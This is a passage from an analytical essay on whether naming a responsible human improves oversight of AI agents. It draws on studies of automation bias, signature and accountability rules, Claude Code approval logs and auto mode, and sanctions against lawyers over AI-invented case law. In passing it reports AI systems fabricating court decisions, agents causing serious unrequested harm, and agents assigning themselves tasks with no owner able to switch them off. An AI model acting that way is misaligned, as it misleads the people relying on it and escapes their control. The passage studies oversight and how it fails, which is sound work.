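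The conditions in Sweden were also unusually good. The radiologists had one narrow question to answer about a familiar kind of image, and they could look at the image itself instead of relying on the AI's description. The researchers could later find out which women had developed cancer. The AI also sorted the scans by risk, so that most scans got one reader and the riskiest got two. Sorting saves effort and makes cancers less rare among the scans that get two readers, which may weaken the low-prevalence effect.

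A deployer could sort an agent's outputs in the same way. If software picked out the riskiest 30 of the day's 300 outputs, and these contained 80% of the faults, the reviewer would have 16 minutes for each instead of 96 seconds, and 8% of them would be faulty instead of 1%. If the reviewer caught 70% of the faults in those 30 and nobody read the rest, about 290 faults a year would get through, compared with 462 if a hurried reviewer read everything and caught 30%. But 132 of the 290 would be in outputs that no human had opened, and under a rule like Sweden's press act the designated human would answer for those too.

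### Remedies

One remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its ranked list of five, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in this output were ones GPT-4 actually made. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and the most accurate of any group.

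But the reasoning did little to help them reject wrong answers. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, much like the radiologists who saw only a single answer (25% to 31%). Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 itself was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). In a comparison of only the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although a regression that adjusted for correctness still favoured it. Explanations seem to help reviewers get more diagnoses right, but a company can't count on them to help its reviewer catch more errors.

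Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's interface to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy where the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, researching the model's answers online made participants more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Giving reviewers time and a search engine therefore does not guarantee a better check.

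Another idea is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried both orders with 70 American doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, against 75% without AI. The difference between 82% and 85% wasn't significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of much less than ten points. But the AI alone did about as well as either group, so following it usually helped. A trial with planted errors might favour judging first. In the orthopaedic study, all the doctors made their own diagnosis first, which may help explain why none of them gave up a correct one.

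The trial also found that when the AI saw the doctor's answers before giving a second opinion, its own list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when it went first. A deployer that uses a second AI to check the designated human's decisions should therefore hide those decisions from it.

A second AI can also point out possible faults, but people may not use the information well. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written comments helped expert developers find more minor problems in code, but not more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an AI warned clinicians when what they had recorded looked wrong or harmful. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 such warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the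 clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a designated human could be prone to both, trusting an agent's work too readily while dismissing another AI's warnings about it.

Planting known errors in the material people check has some of the best support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and showing the students afterwards where it was, made them better at finding the Ts in the original displays without causing more false alarms. Airports in many countries similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and retrain screeners who miss too many.

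Planting targets has limited benefit. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped people find only targets that resembled them, so if an employer plants wrong dates, checkers will mostly get better at catching wrong dates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, though it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve on having two people read each scan.

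Planted errors would measure checkers' attention even if they didn't improve it. An employer who plants 12 faults a day has 240 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the detection rate for that kind of fault to within about six percentage points. The agent's own faults couldn't replace them, because there would be only about 60 in that time and nobody would know which outputs contained them.

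A simpler measure is to make outputs easy to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If approving an output takes one click and rejecting it requires a long form, the form discourages rejection. An organisation that wants written reasons for rejections should also ask for them for approvals.

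### Reviewers with something to lose

Most of these participants risked nothing by being wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for being disconnected from practice and mostly using artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to think this matters. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that didn't find the bias were of that kind.

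This supports the view that a designated human would do better than a volunteer. It isn't decisive, because Dratsch's radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were also experts on a familiar task. Radiologists have more at stake than online workers, but they also know more, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Researchers can't ethically threaten volunteers with prosecution, so they use milder incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that a target's frequency affected the search more than its reward did. Becker and colleagues reported that filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect. Experiments that make people justify their decisions to someone come closer to legal responsibility, but the consequences are still much milder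 than a criminal charge.

Participants in a laboratory session also can't demand better logs, turn down half the workload or resign, as a designated human could. Experiments therefore underestimate how well a reviewer with those powers would do. They overestimate how well someone would do after a year in the job, because participants don't have to stay alert for months and have little reason to reject sound work to protect themselves.

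That experiment suggests that a legal penalty would help least when the person checking is confident that the code is right, as the programmers were in most of the failures. The threat of prosecution may well slow down someone who rushes a check because nothing depends on it, but it gives people a reason to keep looking only if they think they may have missed something.

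## Studies of signatures and personal accountability

Most experiments on machine errors hold nobody responsible for the result. For *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick returned to their flight simulator and made different groups of students accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, tracking a target or responding quickly. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. Accountability for tracking or speed didn't help in the same way.

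A deployer could easily name a responsible reviewer and still reward speed over accuracy. Suppose a bank makes a reviewer legally responsible for wrongly frozen accounts, then assesses that reviewer every month on the number of proposals cleared. The reviewer will probably never have to defend their accuracy in court, but they see the manager who measures their speed every day.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) ran a similar test on airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits and found that, unlike with students, making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards and hadn't assigned the feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. *The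 ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report on both students and pilots, likewise gives its result for people who "perceived themselves as accountable".

Some pilots remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared on their instruments. A reviewer could therefore sign a statement that they checked an output, believe it, and be mistaken.

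The difference plausibly arises because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and want to survive, so answering to an experimenter as well adds little. Auditors may be in the same position. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment by Edward Russo and colleagues on how people distort new information to favour whichever option is already ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion to a limited extent among salespeople, but not among auditors. If this explanation is right, naming a responsible human would have the most effect where nobody currently answers for an agent, and the least at a hospital or bank whose staff already have professional duties.

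The machine's reliability also matters. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Both aids were wrong far more often than an agent that gets 99 outputs in 100 right, so the students were often reminded not to trust them too readily.

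### Which kinds of accountability help

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached a decision, not just how it turned out. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

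People who know what their audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to think of the objections a critic might raise. Once they have committed to a view, they put their effort into defending it instead. In Tetlock's early experiments, people who expected to justify their judgement to an unknown audience remembered the evidence in a legal case better and did not give too much weight to what they read first.

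A designated human would meet some of these conditions. They know beforehand that they will have to answer for the agent's work, and a court has a legitimate reason to ask. They also can't be sure what a court will expect of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* noted in October 2026 that no court had yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its work.

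But employees answer to their manager as well as the court, and they know the manager usually wants the work to keep moving. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined what help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, which draws on a brief from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases and too little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified.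 Some local managers discouraged overrides and others banned them, because each one attracted attention from superiors. Advisers had an incentive to follow the algorithm because they then had nothing to explain. Naming them on the decisions would not have removed that incentive unless somebody outside the office also examined the decisions they had not overridden.

Tetlock adds that people shouldn't feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. This condition is hard to meet when someone approves a long series of outputs. A reviewer who notices a fault in the 5,000th output may realise that they approved several hundred earlier ones with the same fault under their own name, so reporting it would mean reporting themselves. A deployer can promise not to punish reviewers who reopen their own approvals, but it can't promise that a prosecutor won't charge them.

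Sweden's press act holds editors accountable for the outcome, while Italy's article 57 holds them accountable for the process. Laboratory research mostly favours process accountability, but a forecasting tournament showed advantages to each. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their methods, their results, both or neither, and followed them for ten months. Those who answered for results forecast more accurately than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for methods were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those who answered for both gained some of each benefit.

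Forecasters can learn from finding out whether they were right, but a reviewer of an agent's work usually hears only about errors that somebody complains about. Outcome accountability would therefore probably work better if the deployer planted known faults and told the reviewer which ones they missed. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considered accountability as a remedy for intelligence failures. It called accountability no panacea and recommended controlled field trials before wide adoption, and the same caution should apply to naming a responsible human for an agent's outputs.

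### Telling doctors that they alone are responsible

The most direct test so far is a randomised trial reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026). In the trial, 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their diagnosis. The four groups differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

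| Group (24 doctors each) | What the doctors were told | Correct final diagnoses out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 142 |
| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible, whether or not AI was involved | 143 |
| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI share responsibility equally | 119 |
| Dynamic responsibility | A reminder to verify and take responsibility whenever the doctor and the AI disagreed | 172 |

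Telling doctors they were fully responsible, the condition closest to naming a responsible human, produced one more correct diagnosis than telling them nothing about responsibility. The trial was small, and the confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so the result can't rule out a useful effect. The trial tested only a statement of responsibility, with no consequences for a wrong diagnosis, and doctors presumably knew already that they answer for their diagnoses.

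The reminders seem to have worked much better, but according to the trial's protocol, doctors in that group also saw how confident the AI was in its answer. This could have helped them decide when to follow it, so some or all of the gain may have nothing to do with responsibility. These doctors also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, and the trial can't show whether they checked the AI's answers better or deferred to a good model at the right times.

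The dynamic group's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap this small must come from comparing average confidence with average accuracy, rather than comparing the two case by case. A doctor who is 72% confident in every case and right in 72% of them would have a gap of zero by the first method and about 0.40 by the second. Doctors could therefore score very well without knowing which of their diagnoses were wrong, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

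Reminders triggered by disagreement also require the person to have their own opinion. The doctors had one because they made their own diagnosis first, but someone who approves an agent's finished report usually doesn't. No reminder appears if the human and the agent make the same mistake.

Another experiment casts doubt on reminders about responsibility in general. Researchers asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system, after telling some that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to verify more, but the information about responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Giving people a reason to suspect a particular output may be more effective than giving them a reason to care.

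Small but real consequences have had more effect. In the experiments behind *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles, some with an AI assistant. Compared with people who had no assistant, they scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* describes the third experiment, in which half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. That half rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, while the other half rejected 20%. At those rates, a reviewer who faces 660 faulty outputs a year would catch 277 with the bonus and feedback, instead of 132.

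Twenty cents helped more with these puzzles than full responsibility did with the doctors, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The instant feedback may explain much of the improvement. Employers can't provide it for real outputs, because if they could tell immediately whether an output was right, they wouldn't need a reviewer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also found that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice. It attributes overreliance partly to the way such decisions are usually set up, with rewards that give people too little reason to think for themselves.

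Expecting a challenge from outside the firm may also prompt people to check AI output. In interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described checking most when they expected an outsider to question a claim. A sales and marketing lead explained that even when an AI's answer looked right, they had to find "the reference points to defend" it. Lerner and Tetlock would predict this, but the evidence is self-reported. Better evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial running until December 2027 that separately varies people's trust in a forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors.

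### Auditors who had to sign

Auditing provides evidence from real work with serious money at stake. A partner at the accounting firm, known as the engagement partner, leads each audit of a company's accounts. Britain began requiring this partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years starting from April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li studied the effect in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013).

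Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they use indirect signs. One is abnormal accruals, which are income and costs that a company has booked without cash changing hands and that its business doesn't explain. Large ones can indicate that managers are manipulating profits. In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies reported profits that just met a target. Auditors qualified their reports more often, meaning they stated a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Carcello and Li compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results generally supported the view that audits had improved.

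In 2009, the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed that partners sign audit reports in their own names, partly because it believed that signing has a psychological effect. Accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and that personal liability would make audits more expensive. After six years of argument, the board settled for requiring firms to name the partner on Form AP, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a public filing. This requirement has applied since 31 January 2017. The partner still signs the report itself with the firm's name.

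Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose and delays fell in the first year of the rule. Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and two colleagues found some similar changes in *What's in a Name?* (2019) when they compared companies with themselves a year earlier. Because audits might have changed that year anyway, they also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the rule affects. If a quality score rises by five points in both groups, the estimated effect of the rule is zero.

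The study had two main comparison groups. One consisted of companies that had already disclosed the partner's name at their annual shareholder meeting, and the other of companies whose auditors signed just before the rule took effect. The apparent improvement mostly disappeared in comparisons with these groups. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect, while the ninth showed that companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their profits. That single result is weak evidence, because with nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first comparison group but not the second.

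Cunningham and colleagues could rule out large effects on the eight measures but not small ones, since the range of plausible effects extended to about a third of a standard deviation. They also looked only at the first year, and a partner whose reputation suffers slowly over several bad audits might not change their habits in that time.

Chan Li worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain their disagreement. One obvious explanation is that a signature on the report affects people more than a line on a form. Steven Harris, a member of the PCAOB's board, argued this when he reluctantly accepted the form as a compromise. But *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence against it. The study examined a rule that made partners in the Netherlands sign, using Britain as a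 comparison, and found no clear improvement.

The psychological evidence on signing is also weaker than the board assumed in 2009. The best-known study, from 2012, reported that people filled out a form more honestly if they signed it at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020 with more than a thousand participants. The journal retracted the original study in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in it.

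Existing accountability may be a better explanation. American partners faced more lawsuits and closer inspection than partners elsewhere, so a name on a form added little accountability, just as the experimenters added little for the pilots. The timing of the British rule may also have mattered. The first signed reports appeared during the financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be nervous whether or not they signed, and a comparison with companies abroad can only partly correct for that.

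Naming a responsible person also works only if somebody uses the name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. Publicity can have unwanted effects too. In a theoretical model by Deng, Kim and Ye, partners whose names are public cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers, and naming affects which partner works for which client. The equivalent for AI agents would be experienced staff refusing to be named for the riskiest agents and leaving them to newcomers.

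An audit partner has far more freedom than most people who would review an agent's work. The partner plans the audit, decides which accounts to test and can assign more staff to a suspicious one. The rise in British fees suggests that partners did more work or charged for the extra risk. A reviewer with a fixed queue of 300 proposals can do neither, so even the encouraging British result may not apply to such reviewers.

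### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and they take responsibility for the controls meant to keep it accurate. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

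Researchers have struggled to isolate the certificate's effect because the same law also changed the rules for auditors and internal controls. A useful episode came just before the law, in the summer of 2002, when the US securities regulator ordered the heads of nearly 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company certified. But Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chiefs certified. Outsiders find a bank's accounts particularly hard to judge, so they may learn more from a personal oath. Neither study measured whether any executive read the accounts more carefully.

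Daniel Cohen and colleagues (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies managed their profits less through accounting adjustments and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act's requirement that executives certify financial reports can't be treated as the sole cause, but the pattern suggests that when a law makes one kind of misconduct riskier for the person who signs, some of it will move to places the signature doesn't cover. A reviewer who signs for an agent's written reports, for example, may pay less attention to the files it changes.

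Many executives also spread the responsibility by having subordinates sign certificates for their own divisions, and these subordinates may ask the same of the people below them. This can be a sensible check, since a divisional head knows things that a chief executive doesn't. But the chief executive can also end up collecting signatures without understanding the accounts any better.

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Friedrich Schwarze objected to the same defence of pleading ignorance when German editors said they hadn't read the article. A certificate that depends on what the signer knew gives an executive some reason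 to avoid learning too much, although the duty to maintain controls is meant to counter this.

### Bank managers with written responsibilities

After the financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that the problem was in someone else's department. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, every senior manager at a bank needs the regulator's approval and a statement of responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map that covers all its activities, so that each one has a manager responsible for it.

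If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, much as the German press law presumed an editor's guilt, but it dropped that plan in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take them. The regulator judges the manager's process, as Lerner and Tetlock would recommend, although an investigation normally starts with a bad outcome.

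One case closely resembles the supervision of an AI system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved the records of about five million customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from the supplier, a sister company called Sabis, that the platform was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis properly. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. The regulator expected Abarca to find out whether the supplier's assurances were justified, though not to test the software personally. It is reasonable to ask the same of somebody who deploys an agent built on another company's model.

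Regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime, and the best-known penalty, £642,430 for the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley in 2018, was for trying to identify a whistleblower. As with Swedish editors, the low number doesn't show whether the rule works. The Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020 was positive, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But these firms were answering their regulator, whose views they knew. The evaluation also had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, so it is much weaker evidence than the audit studies.

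The regime is also expensive to run. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed simplifying it, aiming to eventually halve the burden on firms. They wanted fewer roles to need advance approval, and the Treasury proposed removing from statute the separate scheme under which firms certify less senior staff every year. They did not propose abolishing senior managers' statements of responsibilities, which suggests that officials consider these worth the paperwork.

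A British bank that ran the loan-servicing agent would already have a senior manager responsible for that part of the business. This manager could cut the 300 daily proposals to 100, pay for two more reviewers or switch the agent off. The person clicking "approve" can do none of these things, so they would be a poor choice to name on the statement.

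## Field records of people approving AI work

Programmers who use coding agents may approve dozens of actions a day, and the companies that sell the agents record these approvals. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

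That figure doesn't distinguish careful users from careless ones, because most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. An experiment Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

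Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review after auto mode would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was also explaining why it wanted to replace the requests with its own product. Even so, real users could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

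### Clicking and watching

A more favourable reading of the logs is that users have stopped checking each step because they watch the work as a whole. According to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Interruptions should have fallen if experienced users had stopped paying attention.

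But a user who has switched off approval requests can only refuse an action by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the study, adds that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves as they learn the product. Not every interruption catches an error, since people also interrupt an agent to add a requirement they forgot.

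The best evidence for the favourable reading comes from the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of requests to run a command. Claude Code presents a plan once, in ordinary language, and the user has a view on what it should contain. Many rejections are presumably matters of preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems, but it is high enough that they are clearly reading the plans.

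Both readings therefore seem right, but about different decisions. People now approve single commands largely by reflex, but they still think about plans. A deployer who wants a designated human to exercise judgement would do better to ask for it a few times a day, on questions the person can understand, than to collect hundreds of approvals.

A person watching an agent's work as a whole can interrupt it, but that won't restore a database the agent has already deleted. This kind of oversight also works only if someone is watching. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The logs don't record whether these users kept watching.

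In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These weren't random samples, and cautious people may have chosen auto mode, so the whole difference can't be credited to its automated check. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of the rival tool Cursor, also argues that people stop reading approval requests after seeing enough of them, though Cursor also sells an automated reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

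A designated human who relies on such a check is responsible for many commands that nobody saw. They instead decide which agent to use, what access it gets and which actions must wait for their approval, much as the editor of a large newspaper decides which stories to see before publication.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Code review gives people more information to judge than a permission request does. A programmer or an agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged requests needed no further changes. Maintainers therefore merged about 46% of all the requests unchanged, far below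 a 97% approval rate.

The submitters had often read the code first, so these figures describe the combined output of an agent and a person. Maintainers also have to keep working with whatever code they merge, so they have a reason to read carefully even if no court or employer gives them one.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI and some without. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three quarters said they read every line of it. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Today's agents are far better than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown is out of date. The reading habits may be too, because people have less reason to read every line when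 the code is usually right.

There is less evidence on faults that surface after the merge. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code faster for a short time, but they had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic analysis tools. A warning isn't necessarily a defect, and more code brings more warnings, but the maintainers had accepted this code, so review had not kept the problems out.

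Maintainers complain mainly about the volume of AI-generated submissions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about one in twenty security reports that year had described a real vulnerability. He ended curl's cash rewards for such reports in January 2026. The Linux kernel's rule that a human must sign for AI-written code is partly a response to the same problem. But a careless submitter can sign with no effort, and the maintainer still needs an hour to find out that the report is wrong.

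Coding agents are adding to the work that people have to review. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that its business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. If review hours stay the same, a 25% increase leaves 20% less time for each request.

### Who owns the agent

A company's first difficulty is often finding out which agents it has. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large organisations. Tools that require little or no programming let ordinary employees build agents, and some companies now have thousands that nobody monitors. Nearly all the interviewees wanted a register that lists every agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is still active. They worried about agents that keep giving themselves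 new tasks with no clear owner to switch them off.

Ownership gets complicated when employees share agents. An agent usually runs with the access rights of whoever built it. One interviewee in healthcare explained that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, people without that access can see the records through the agent. The register would list the colleague as the owner, even though someone else would be instructing the agent.

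Interviewees also doubted that deployers could oversee every agent and its decisions. If a company divided 3,000 agents among 30 owners, each owner would have 100 agents. Spending ten minutes a week on each would take nearly 17 hours, on top of the owner's usual job. A register that named an owner for every agent would satisfy an auditor whether or not the owners spent that time.

The same study surveyed 370 executives. About 80% rated automatic blocks on rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper reports only the share who chose "highly critical" (40%), so the figures don't show that executives value oversight less. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these problems is, but they do suggest that companies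 need to do more than name owners, since they can't assign an owner to an agent they don't know about.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Courts have the longest record of named professionals answering for AI-drafted text. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each motion or brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents such a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

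The Supreme Court has long held that signing a court filing certifies that the signer has read it and looked into the facts and the law. Good faith is no defence, because judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Lawyers also cannot delegate the duty to a colleague or a machine. This is mostly the arrangement that supporters of a designated human want, since the signer is named, has relevant training, can refuse to sign and has something to lose.

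The rule doesn't cover disputes over the exchange of evidence, so judges in those disputes rely on local rules or their general power to discipline lawyers. Courts disagree about whether a judge must find bad faith before imposing sanctions that the other side didn't request. State courts have their own versions of the rule. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeal court fined a lawyer $7,500 in December 2025 and held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its errors, whether or not AI produced them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state that has amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

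### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, an injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York, one of the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents. He couldn't practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague didn't check the research, and at least six of the decisions cited in the brief did not exist.

When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two men stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. According to the entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them less for the original error than for failing as gatekeepers and then persisting. In this case,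 the first in the series, the lawyer whose signature was supposed to guarantee the brief had not checked its contents.

### How many cases, and what they cost

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

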